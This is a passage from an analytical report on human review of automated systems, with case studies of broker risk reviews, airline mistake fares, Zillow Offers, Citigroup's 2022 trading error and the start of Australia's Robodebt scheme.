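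In these cases, as in Poland's job centres, substantive review may never have begun, even though the rule stayed in force and people signed the forms. None of the cases clearly shows a good review getting worse. Knight's first assessment was already little more than a list. Merrill had excessive limits in place in July 2011, the month the rule took effect, and Wedbush's only review barely addressed the subject.

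More recent evidence comes from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, still lists failure to document the annual review among the problems its staff found. Some firms, for instance, had no list of the systems and limits they had reviewed. FINRA does not give the number of firms, and poor records do not prove that a review was poor. FINRA also recommends analysing whether a limit would stop a mistaken order, such as a large one in a thinly traded stock, which is the kind of test Merrill needed.

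FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025) includes a clearer example of missing review, in which a firm failed to test its supervisory controls annually or obtain the chief executive's certifications. But the summary does not mention the Market Access Rule, and FINRA has similar annual requirements of its own, so the case may not involve that rule.

### Brokers that nobody charged

The SEC estimates that about 500 brokers are subject to the Market Access Rule, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. Knight, Merrill, Wedbush and Wilson-Davis are less than 1% of them, so their cases cannot show how common hollow reviews are among the rest.

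In all four cases, the SEC also found faulty controls, and some of the firms had caused visible disruption. Regulators' routine examinations may uncover empty reviews at firms that have had no accident, but the results are mostly private.

The number of cases is also a poor guide to whether reviews are improving. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that FINRA's disciplinary actions of all kinds fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025. Either better compliance or weaker enforcement could explain the fall.

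Cost gives firms a reason to keep reviews short. The SEC estimates that complying with the rule takes each broker about 160 hours a year. At the SEC's estimate of $447.92 an hour, that is nearly $72,000 in staff time, about three times Davis's penalty for three years of faulty certificates. The estimate is an average and includes compliance work besides the review, so a small broker's review may cost much less. The risk of a large trading loss is a stronger incentive than either amount, but a firm that has never had such a loss may underestimate that risk.

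### Regulation SCI

The SEC took a different approach with Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which it proposed in March 2013, seven months after Knight's failure, and adopted in late 2014. The rule addresses the reliability of important market systems and covers exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems (venues that match buyers and sellers without being exchanges).

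These organisations must also carry out a yearly "SCI review". The reviewers must be objective and have suitable experience. Their report goes to senior management, and then to the board and the SEC. A broker can keep its Market Access Rule review on file until an examiner asks for it, but Regulation SCI requires a report to the SEC every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. The reports are confidential, so the public cannot judge whether SCI reviews are more substantive than brokers' reviews.

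WilmerHale noticed that several of the SEC's criticisms of Knight resembled requirements in the proposed regulation, including those on installing and testing code. But neither the proposal nor the final rule covered brokers in general. In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers. One of the proposed thresholds was 10% of trading in listed stocks, roughly Knight's share in 2012. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving most brokers to review their own order routers under the Market Access Rule.

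## Airline mistake fares and Zillow Offers

Airlines occasionally sell tickets for a small fraction of the intended price, and in 2021 the property company Zillow bought thousands of houses for more than it could resell them for. In both cases, software produced prices that bound the company once a customer accepted. Neither failure is known to have led to a human review requirement. US regulators made airlines bear the cost of mistaken fares but later let them cancel such tickets, while Zillow closed its house-buying business.

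### How a wrong fare reaches buyers

Airlines send their fares to electronic systems that combine them with schedules and seat availability. These systems supply the information to travel agents, other airlines and the public, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. DOT Issues New Air Travel Consumer Protection Rulemaking Initiatives* (2016). Booking software then takes the payment and confirms the ticket, usually without anyone at the airline looking at the price, so a wrong fare can keep selling until somebody notices it.

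On 17 March 2015, a technical error at American Airlines cut the base fare for some business-class trips to Beijing and Shanghai to $0 or $20. With taxes and fees, tickets cost $400 to $800 instead of the usual average of $4,500 to $5,000. Customers made 1,194 reservations in the five hours the error lasted, according to the Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2015). American said it had taken fewer than 100 a day on the same routes during the same hours over the previous five days.

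American argued that social media posts had attracted many of these buyers and made clear that the fare was a mistake. One post read "DO NOT CALL THE AIRLINE". People who hunt for such fares have good reason not to alert the airline to the error, as a puzzled customer might.

### The rule that made airlines pay

In April 2011 the US Department of Transportation issued a rule, 14 CFR 399.88, that bars airlines and other sellers from raising the price of a flight after a customer has paid in full. The only exception is an increase in a government tax or fee.

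The Department of Transportation's enforcement office explained in June 2012 that the rule also covered mistaken fares, and that an airline could not avoid it by reserving a right to cancel in its contract with the passenger, as the department's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares* recounts. Airlines generally had to honour the tickets unless they could prove that a customer had acted fraudulently or manipulated the booking system, according to *DOT Reverses Its Policy Requiring Airlines to Honor Mistaken Fares* by the aviation lawyer Mosner (2015).

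The department gave airlines a financial reason to check their fares but did not require them to. An airline could have people approve unusual fares, program a minimum price, or accept an occasional loss.

Airlines continued to make errors after the rule took effect. The department acknowledged "a number of" incidents but gave no count and no comparison with earlier years, so it is unclear whether the rule reduced mistakes.

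The hardest test of the rule came on 11 February 2015, when United Airlines' Danish website showed very low fares because of an error in converting prices to Danish kroner. Buyers had to give Denmark as their billing country to complete a purchase, and some who lived elsewhere did so. In less than two weeks, thousands of buyers asked the Department of Transportation to make United honour the tickets, according to the department's *Office of Aviation Enforcement and Proceedings Determination Regarding United Airlines Mistaken Fare* (2015).

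The department declined because United had not marketed the fares to consumers in the United States. The department was also concerned that some buyers had misrepresented where they lived.

American made its error five weeks later and honoured the tickets of the 804 passengers who had already paid. But it cancelled 605 reservations that customers had placed on a free 24-hour hold. This broke a separate rule on holds, and more than 100 people complained to the department. In a settlement that November, American neither admitted nor denied the violations but offered those customers either an economy ticket with a base fare of zero or a cheaper business-class ticket.

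### A temporary policy that lasted

On 8 May 2015 the enforcement office announced that it would stop enforcing the ban on price increases for mistaken fares if the airline showed that the fare was a mistake, refunded the ticket, and repaid any reasonable expenses the buyer could document, such as a non-refundable hotel booking or a visa fee. *DOT Will No Longer Make Airlines Honor Mistake Fares*, a post on the blog View from the Wing, described this as basically a return to the department's approach in 2009, after British Airways had sold mistaken fares to India.

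The department did not define what counts as proof. Cranky Flier's *The DOT Temporarily Stops Penalizing Airlines for Mistake Fares* criticized the lack of a numerical threshold. By contrast, after the Flash Crash, US stock exchanges replaced officials' judgment about which trades to cancel with published percentages. Department officials kept the discretion to decide whether a fare was a mistake, so people review these errors, but only after customers have paid.

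The policy was meant to last only until the Department of Transportation issued a final rule that specifically addressed mistaken fares, and it had already asked for comments on how to handle purchases made in "bad faith". In November 2016, however, the department's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) put the issue off to a later rule.

The policy appears to still be in place more than eleven years after the announcement. *Buying a Ticket*, a Department of Transportation consumer guide that was online in April 2026, says an airline may cancel a booking such as a $1 first-class ticket from New York to Dubai if it refunds the buyer and covers their expenses.

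The ban itself also remains in the regulations. The text in eCFR's *Prohibition on post-purchase price increase*, current to 17 August 2026, still contains no exception for mistakes. The Department of Transportation amended the section in July 2026, restoring earlier wording after a court struck down its 2024 rule on airline fees.

Also in July 2026, the Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026) proposed withdrawing nine guidance documents on fare advertising, but not the mistaken-fare policy. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) describes the department's actions that month as a turn towards lighter regulation. A department that wants to reduce burdens on airlines has little reason to make them honour mistaken fares again. It could do so without a new rule, though, because the 2015 policy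 is only a decision not to enforce an existing one.

### What cheaper mistakes do to checking

American's fares give a rough idea of what the policy is worth to an airline. The 804 passengers who had paid got their tickets for $3,700 to $4,600 less than the usual average, a total discount of about $3.0 million to $3.7 million. American lost less than that, because many of these passengers would never have paid $4,500 to fly to China, and some of the seats might otherwise have stayed empty.

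Suppose American could have cancelled the tickets instead, and each passenger had spent $300 on nonrefundable hotels and connecting flights. American would have refunded the fares and paid out about $241,000, less than a tenth of the discount. An airline that expects one such error a year can justify spending much less to prevent it when cancellation is allowed.

Being able to cancel mistaken sales also changes when a check is useful. When a completed sale was final, an airline had to catch the error before anyone paid, so prior approval of unusual fares was valuable. Once it could cancel, its costs depended on how much buyers spent before they learned of the cancellation, which favours monitoring sales as they happen and cancelling quickly. Mosner predicted that having to repay expenses would force airlines to detect mistakes fast, though she thought it might be difficult to notify passengers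 who had bought through a travel agent.

Neither approach gives an airline a reason to prefer human reviewers to software. A simple automatic limit could have rejected a business-class base fare of $0, and someone approving thousands of ordinary fares a day might easily start approving them without checking.

The department's policy and its order against American do not describe how airlines check fares before publishing them. Some airlines may have added their own human checks, but the policy does not require airlines to keep or disclose them.

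Buyers now bear part of the burden. Even someone who gets a refund and the price of a hotel room has spent time collecting receipts and may have to book again at a higher fare. The Points Guy's *DOT Speaks on Mistake Fares* includes a complaint to the department that airlines weren't paying these claims promptly. The department answered by restating the policy.

### How Zillow priced homes

Zillow was best known for its Zestimates, the automated estimates of home values that it publishes online. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes, made light repairs and resold them, a business the industry calls iBuying. An algorithm predicted what a home would be worth in a few months, and Zillow offered a price that allowed for repairs and a small profit, according to The Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow*.

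An error that hardly matters to someone browsing a website can be expensive for a company that buys homes at the estimated price. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in 2021 the median error of a Zestimate was 2% for homes listed for sale and 6.9% for other homes. For unlisted homes worth $400,000, a 6.9% median error means that half the estimates are off by more than $27,600.

A company can lose money even if its estimates are right on average, because owners know things about their homes that the algorithm doesn't account for. Mind Matters (2021) gives the examples of an awkward layout and a house next door with pit bulls and cars on blocks. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the algorithm values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000, so the average is correct. If the first owner refuses and the second accepts, the company overpays by $20,000 on the only house it buys.

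Local experts can correct some of these errors, and Zillow used them at first. It hired local estate agents to price homes and compared their figures with the algorithm's. A team of property experts at its Seattle headquarters then vetted the offers. This was full prior approval, which Zillow chose to set up before anything had gone wrong.

### Whether Zillow sidelined its specialists

Zillow later cut back this human work to make offers faster, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The change came under Rich Barton, a co-founder who became chief executive about nine months after Zillow Offers started. Automation also lowered costs and helped Zillow buy more homes, which executives thought was necessary to make a profit.

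The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* similarly reports that Zillow relied mostly on the Zestimate and had removed most human involvement, though pricing specialists, and occasionally agents, still helped resolve discrepancies in valuations and find comparable sales.

The Real Deal and Bloomberg Businessweek both reported that the human role shrank, and this is probably true. But The Real Deal relied on an unnamed person familiar with the company, and Bloomberg Businessweek relied on interviews that included current and former employees, competitors and business partners. Competitors had an interest in blaming Zillow's choices rather than the line of business they were also in. Barton declined to be interviewed. Neither report establishes that Zillow formally barred its specialists from changing a price.

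Some evidence also suggests that specialists were still valuing homes in 2021. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blog Views by the Bay (2021), reported that under a plan called Project Ketchup, Zillow offered well above the market value that both its algorithm and its analysts had chosen. If this report is right, the analysts' loss of influence over the algorithm mattered less than it first seems, because managers were prepared to exceed both figures.

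Before the failure, managers deliberately reduced this review to save time and money. By the definitions used for other cases here, it therefore doesn't count as a review that lapsed because reviewers grew careless.

### The buying spree of 2021

House prices rose rapidly in early 2021, and Zillow's forecasts were too low. Owners turned down its offers, so it bought fewer homes than it wanted. In the second quarter it raised its offers. Redfin, a competitor with its own home-buying service, had started making more cautious offers in March.

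Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. An employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, though executives wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said, as quoted in Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021). The 74% figure can't be typical of the whole business, because Zillow said that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted. But where owners did accept that often, it was a sign that the offers were too generous.

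Zillow also couldn't repair and sell the homes fast enough, even though it hired 2,500 people in nine months. It had owned the homes it sold in March for a median of about 50 days. By October the median had risen to 84 days, and each extra day added interest, tax and insurance costs.

In mid-October Zillow paused new offers until the end of the year and blamed shortages of labour and supplies. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers. It expected to write down as much as $569 million on homes it owned or had agreed to buy, and to cut a quarter of its roughly 8,000 staff. The business had lost more than $380 million in the third quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zillow’s flipping halt marks major collapse in housing push*.

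### The algorithm, or the people who used it

Barton said Zillow was closing Zillow Offers mainly because house prices were unpredictable. He also said that the business would need to be at least ten times larger to succeed, which could expose the whole company to billions of dollars in losses.

Many accounts blame the software. Wired's *Why Zillow Couldn’t Make Algorithmic House Pricing Work* (2021) says Zillow badly misread the market when it tried to use its algorithm to buy and sell homes. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes the pricing tool as allegedly not accurate enough. Bloomberg Businessweek, however, concluded from its interviews that Zillow had misused the tools, and that bad data and faulty code were not the cause.

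The size of the loss helps decide between these accounts. Kahn (2021) reported in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* that Zillow had 9,800 homes to sell and another 8,200 under contract, and expected to lose 5% to 7% across all of them. Random errors on 18,000 homes would largely cancel out, because the algorithm would value some too high and others too low. An average loss of 5% or more means something pushed most of the prices in the same direction.

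Zillow's decision to raise its offers fits the timing of its large losses in 2021 better than owners' superior knowledge of their homes does. Its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told analysts that the company had decided it needed to increase the pace of its purchases. Owners accept high offers and refuse low ones, but that problem had existed since 2018, so it doesn't explain why the losses became so large that year.

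Kahn also describes a Bank of America review of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. In Austin, prices had risen an average of 6% a year over five years, but Zillow had paid prices that implied a rise of 27% a year since the homes were last sold. It was listing those homes for an average of 7% less than it had paid. The review left out homes that Zillow had already sold, which may have been better purchases.

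The cooling market and the repair backlog made things worse, because a home that takes 84 days to sell is exposed to falling demand for longer than one that takes 50. But Zillow chose to buy homes faster than its contractors could repair them, and Redfin's caution in March suggests that a company could see the risk at the time. The growth target is therefore the best-supported main cause, and the algorithm's errors allowed Zillow to keep overpaying without noticing.

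In the original review, local agents could have spotted individual homes that the algorithm had overvalued, but they could not have stopped managers from adding a premium to every offer or buying more homes than the company could repair. Preventing that would have required someone with the authority to cap total purchases. Knight Capital's reviewers similarly confirmed that individual controls worked without asking what would limit the firm's total losses.

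Redfin kept more people involved. Its specialists checked the comparable sales behind every offer, and its inspectors visited every home, according to The Real Deal. Orchard, a start-up that also valued homes with software, had people review about 30% of cases, including those with too few comparable sales. That arrangement sends reviewers the cases where they are most likely to help. Even with careful pricing, iBuying remained risky, and Redfin closed its home-buying service in November 2022.

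Closing Zillow Offers was a more reliable remedy than promising better review, because it stopped Zillow from buying houses at all. But about 2,000 people lost their jobs, and other firms kept buying homes at prices set with the help of software.

### What Opendoor did with its own pricing

Opendoor, the rival Zillow had been trying to catch, said on its website in 2021 that its pricing teams included property professionals. It then lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 as the housing market weakened. That loss might have been a reason to give those professionals a larger role.

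The public evidence suggests that Opendoor is moving towards more automation. Kaz Nejatian, who became chief executive in 2025, has promised to rebuild it as a software and AI company. According to Inman's *Opendoor Pushes AI Pivot Amid Stock Volatility* (2026), the company uses AI to speed up underwriting (deciding whether to buy a home and on what terms), standardise inspection data and improve its valuations, partly to reduce manual steps.

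A company can automate the paperwork and still have someone approve each offer, so a drop in manual steps need not mean that people make fewer decisions about price. Opendoor's public statements don't make clear whether people now make fewer of these decisions, or whether staff can still change or veto a price that the software proposes.

Opendoor also began buying homes much faster. It bought 1,706 in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1,169 the quarter before, and 537 in one week of February 2026, according to Real Estate News (2026). Nejatian credited changes in pricing strategy, product and operations. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) also cites "more accurate pricing" and "disciplined selection".

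Nejatian said AI had let Opendoor expand its reach from about one in three homeowners to nearly all homeowners in the 48 contiguous states. He said people might expect such growth to bring "sloppy underwriting", but Opendoor had seen the opposite, as quoted in RISMedia's *Opendoor Positive on Achieving Goals Despite Mixed Earnings Report* (2026). It was early to judge, because a company that buys houses learns whether it paid too much only when it sells them, and in February most of the new purchases were still to come.

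Opendoor's results for the third quarter of 2026 were worse. It bought 4,865 homes and sold 2,728, which left it with $2.57 billion of unsold property, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026). The share of its homes that had been on the market for more than 120 days doubled in three months, from 9% to 18%. Opendoor lost $218 million in the quarter, including a $53 million reduction in the value of homes it still held.

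That reduction is about 2% of the inventory, well below the 5% to 7% that Zillow expected to lose. Opendoor blames a slow housing market for missing its profit goal, and it is unclear from the figures whether its software set offers too high. But Opendoor has repeated the most damaging part of Zillow's strategy by buying homes much faster than it could sell them. It told investors that it would focus on selling its existing homes in the fourth quarter.

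## Citigroup's 2022 trading error and the warnings a trader could override

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders to sell $444 billion. The bank's software displayed 711 warnings, and the trader clicked past all those that a trader could override. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

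The software warned the trader who had made the original error, but for most of the orders it let that same trader override the warnings. EU and UK rules also required other people to monitor this kind of trading as it happened, and those monitors did not stop it either.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks. In May 2024 they fined Citigroup's London broker a total of about £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

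According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells products that track the price of shares or an index. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader set out to sell European shares to offset part of the risk Citigroup would take on. A tool the desk sometimes used to build such orders was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system.

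The system had one field for an amount of money and another for a number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 orders, one per stock, totaling $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that was wrong that morning. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them. This resembles automation bias, although the trader didn't exactly dismiss the contrary evidence, having never looked at it.

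### One button for 646 warnings

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed the 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) attributes 65 of them to hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the other 646 to soft blocks.

The hard blocks cancelled any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The soft blocks produced a warning if an order exceeded $50 million or 30% of the stock's average daily trading, or if the whole basket exceeded $100 million.

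The pop-up offered two choices, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". One click on the second dismissed all 646 soft warnings, and the trader did not have to scroll down first. The whole list filled 40 screens. Orders began to reach Citigroup's trading algorithm at 8:56:40, so the trader probably spent no more than 40 seconds on this pop-up and the confirmation screen that followed. To read every warning in that time, the trader would have had to read almost 18 a second.

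The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and didn't give a figure because of the missing price data. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the basket's total value.

The pop-up also made it hard to see how many orders were oversized, which was a useful clue. The intended basket of $58 million spread over 349 stocks would have averaged about $166,000 a stock, far below the $50 million threshold, and its total would have been below $100 million. It should therefore have produced few warnings about size, if any. A single line giving that number would have been more useful than the full list.

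A second pop-up, "Final Trade Confirmation", showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total, almost 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK". Poor layout explains this step less well than the previous one. The FCA does not report why the trader accepted the total. Perhaps the trader had already checked it once and treated this screen as a formality.

### What stopped the orders

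The basket passed through these checks in turn:

| Check | Result | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | Cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks in the order system | Trader overrode them all | None | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation screen | Trader clicked "OK" | None | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | Rejected 7 orders | $7 billion | $189 billion |
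| Automatic suspensions during trading | Paused 242 orders | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The algorithm rejected the seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, so it stopped $7 billion largely by luck.

The hard blocks worked far better than the soft ones, but they were still badly set. The $2 billion limit for one stock was about 34 times the entire intended sale. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the orders over the rest of the day, which left time for the suspensions to take effect and for someone to notice the error.

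A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used such a block since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The bank never extended the block to the European desk.

### The people watching the orders

Citigroup could also have caught the error through live monitoring. The team that usually watched orders from the bank's own traders was short-staffed, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. Because of planned leave that morning, the team handed its work to a desk that normally watched orders from outside clients. The handover took place at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared.

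Within six seconds of the first order reaching the algorithm, the monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. Staff could see that the alerts all came from the same desk and trader, but nobody passed them on. As European share prices fell, the people on the monitoring desk answered clients' questions about the drop, called other trading desks and searched newswires for the cause. After the trader had cancelled the order, a senior manager told them that Citigroup's own order was the cause.

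Citigroup had also set up an independent monitoring team in 2018 to meet a regulatory requirement. The team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts it received about suspended orders. The team emailed the monitoring desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error alone. According to the PRA, the trader opened a risk screen at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a positive position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. One index of European shares had by then fallen more than 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

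The risk screen and the final confirmation screen both displayed an obviously wrong figure. The trader noticed the error on the risk screen while checking a colleague's work, but missed the one on the confirmation screen while trying to complete an order. One example is weak evidence, but it supports having someone other than the person placing an order confirm it.

### What Citigroup knew beforehand

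The PRA examined Citigroup's controls from April 2018 to May 2022 and found that the bank had known about many of the weaknesses for years.

In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Monitoring staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares. They didn't see the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

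In response to the trading failure, Citigroup told the PRA that traders would need a senior desk head's approval before sending an order with no price limit. The PRA does not report how many orders desk heads refused or whether the approvals were still happening in 2022.

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that managers of European share trading did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, including in the order system that the Delta One desk used. The auditors warned that mistaken orders could go through and disrupt the market. In October, compliance staff also reported that share-trading managers were not monitoring overrides. Neither regulator says how often traders overrode the warnings, and Citigroup may not have known.

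A smaller incident suggests that traders routinely dismissed warnings. In November 2020, a Delta One trader closed a pop-up in the same system, which warned that the software was about to apply price limits to a basket of orders. The warning was accurate. A software update had applied the limits by mistake, and Citigroup suffered a minor loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

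Citigroup's rules also required a committee to approve changes to certain automatic limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed one of these limits about 985 times without approval, and 31 of the changes were increases. The traders didn't know they needed approval.

The bank also reviewed its mandatory limits every year. An outside review in 2022 found that the bank's review the previous year had missed a wrongly recorded limit, and that the bank's records omitted the price and daily volume limits in the Delta One desk's order system. As at Knight Capital, an annual review is of little use for controls that are not on the reviewers' list.

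The clearest case of neglect involved an automatic control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. Citigroup set the threshold at 5% in 2015, raised it to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and then did not review it for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 this control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

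When the PRA asked banks to assess their trading controls, Citigroup reported weaknesses in all 11 areas and planned 59 improvements. The PRA accepts that the bank fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had identified during the four years. Citigroup planned to fix the rest by the end of 2025.

### Tighter limits after the error

Citigroup made its most urgent changes within 11 days:

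- It lowered the hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.
- It returned the price-movement threshold to 5%.
- It gave the European desk a $4 billion hard limit for a whole basket.
- It added a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading.

These are all automatic limits. The FCA's account of the changes does not mention redesigning the pop-up or requiring a second person to approve large baskets. The immediate response was to rely less on human judgment, as it was after the Flash Crash.

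The PRA also required an independent review of the bank's share-trading controls in July 2022. The reviewer thought Citigroup's quick changes were a positive step towards preventing a repeat, but criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time. Nobody had tested what would happen to a mistaken order that got past a soft block in one system and continued into the next.

The new limits would stop another $444 billion basket, but a person would still have to catch smaller errors. If a trader typed an extra zero and turned $58 million into $580 million, the total would be far below the $4 billion hard limit, and the average order would be only about $1.7 million. If Citigroup kept its other thresholds, the $100 million basket warning might be the only one to appear, and the trader could override it. A much lower hard limit would catch this mistake but also block legitimate large trades,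 which is why banks use soft blocks.

### What EU and UK rules already required

The EU adopted its main law on financial markets, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), in 2014, after the Flash Crash and Knight Capital's failure. Its detailed requirements for trading algorithms are in Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Firms have had to comply since January 2018, and the UK kept the requirements after leaving the EU.

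RTS 6 combines automatic limits with two kinds of human review. Firms must block or cancel orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume. The trader in charge of each algorithm and an independent risk function must also monitor all the firm's algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts appearing within five seconds. Citigroup's first alerts appeared about that quickly, so the delay came when people had to act on them.

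Every year, firms must also review their algorithms, how they approve and supervise them, their plans for disruptions, and their overall compliance. The risk management function leads the review, senior management approves the resulting report, and internal auditors check it where a firm has them.

Having a person approve each order does not exempt a firm from these duties. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the work of national regulators, says that trading can still be algorithmic when a trader authorises orders before they go out, because an algorithm may have decided an order's price, timing or size.

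### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024 to follow up on what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where share prices fell during Citigroup's error. ESMA announced in July 2025 that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", as quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA's summary does not include how many firms fell short.

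The UK results were somewhat better. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined 10 specialist trading firms and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Their annual self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. But some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6 entirely, such as training compliance staff. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little to challenge how the algorithms traded. Some firms also relied on a few people to close a large number of alerts about possible market abuse, while others had someone recheck a random sample of closed alerts.

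The FCA's sample of ten specialist firms is small, and the firms may not resemble a bank like Citigroup. The FCA relied on self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Its published findings are good evidence that firms carry out the yearly review, but they do not include a test of whether monitoring staff would notice and stop a bad order.

Parts of ESMA's 2026 briefing read like a response to Citigroup's pop-up. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Several soft blocks in a row should alert the staff who monitor trading. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit, with risk and compliance staff involved.

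ESMA (2026) notes that none of this advice is binding. RTS 6 does not require soft blocks, though ESMA strongly recommends them. ESMA expects firms to count how often their controls are triggered, but it does not specifically ask them to count how often traders override the warnings. Without that figure, a firm will struggle to tell whether its traders still take the warnings seriously.

### Did review decay, or was it never possible?

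One reading of the case is that Citigroup once had effective human review and let it weaken. The price threshold fits this reading well, because the bank chose 15% for an emergency and its staff never checked whether that level still made sense. The monitoring team had also been one person short for a year, which is another sign of decay.

The pop-up, however, probably never allowed substantive review of large baskets. Neither regulator describes an earlier version that made traders read the warnings or explain an override. The design combined trivial and serious warnings in one list, hid most of them, and let the trader dismiss all the soft ones at once. A careful trader could have clicked "Cancel all" and started again, but could not realistically have judged 646 warnings one by one.

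Habit may have made matters worse, because traders saw the pop-up often. It showed a total of $196 billion, so the trader who clicked "OK" had the information needed to stop. Without figures on overrides from earlier years, it is impossible to say whether traders had once been more careful.

Hiring another monitor and reviewing thresholds on schedule would address the decay, but neither would make the pop-up readable. ESMA's suggestion that traders enter the details again could help, depending on which details. A trader who had to retype the number of units might have typed 58 million again. If the software had asked for the total in dollars, that figure would not have matched the $196 billion about to go out.

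## Robodebt and the promise to put people back into benefit decisions

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2020 and used software to claim back welfare payments, often from people who owed nothing. Knight, Citigroup and Zillow bore much of the loss from their own mistakes, but Robodebt's mistakes harmed current and former benefit recipients, who had to prove the government wrong. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, puts it at more than 400,000 in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

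After a change of government and a public inquiry, ministers promised in November 2023 to put humans "back at the centre" of these services. But the inquiry had not recommended that a person approve each automated decision, and no general law on such decisions has followed. By May 2024 the same government had decided to stop aged care assessors from overriding an algorithm. After a revolt in the Senate, it now plans to allow some exceptions.

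### How averaging created a debt

In Australia, an unemployed person's benefit depends mostly on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each person, often as a single total for the year.

Robodebt compared the two records. If they didn't match, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, asked the recipient to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, sometimes for work done years earlier. If the recipient didn't answer or couldn't find old payslips, the software divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. Any apparent overpayment became a debt.

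A simplified example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight and still get the full benefit, but loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar earned. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full $500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights.

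Centrelink has no earnings on record for her, because she had no reason to report any while she wasn't claiming. The tax office has $26,000. The software resolves the mismatch like this:

- assumed earnings: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- benefit due on those earnings: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50
- supposed overpayment: $500 − $50 = $450 a fortnight
- debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850

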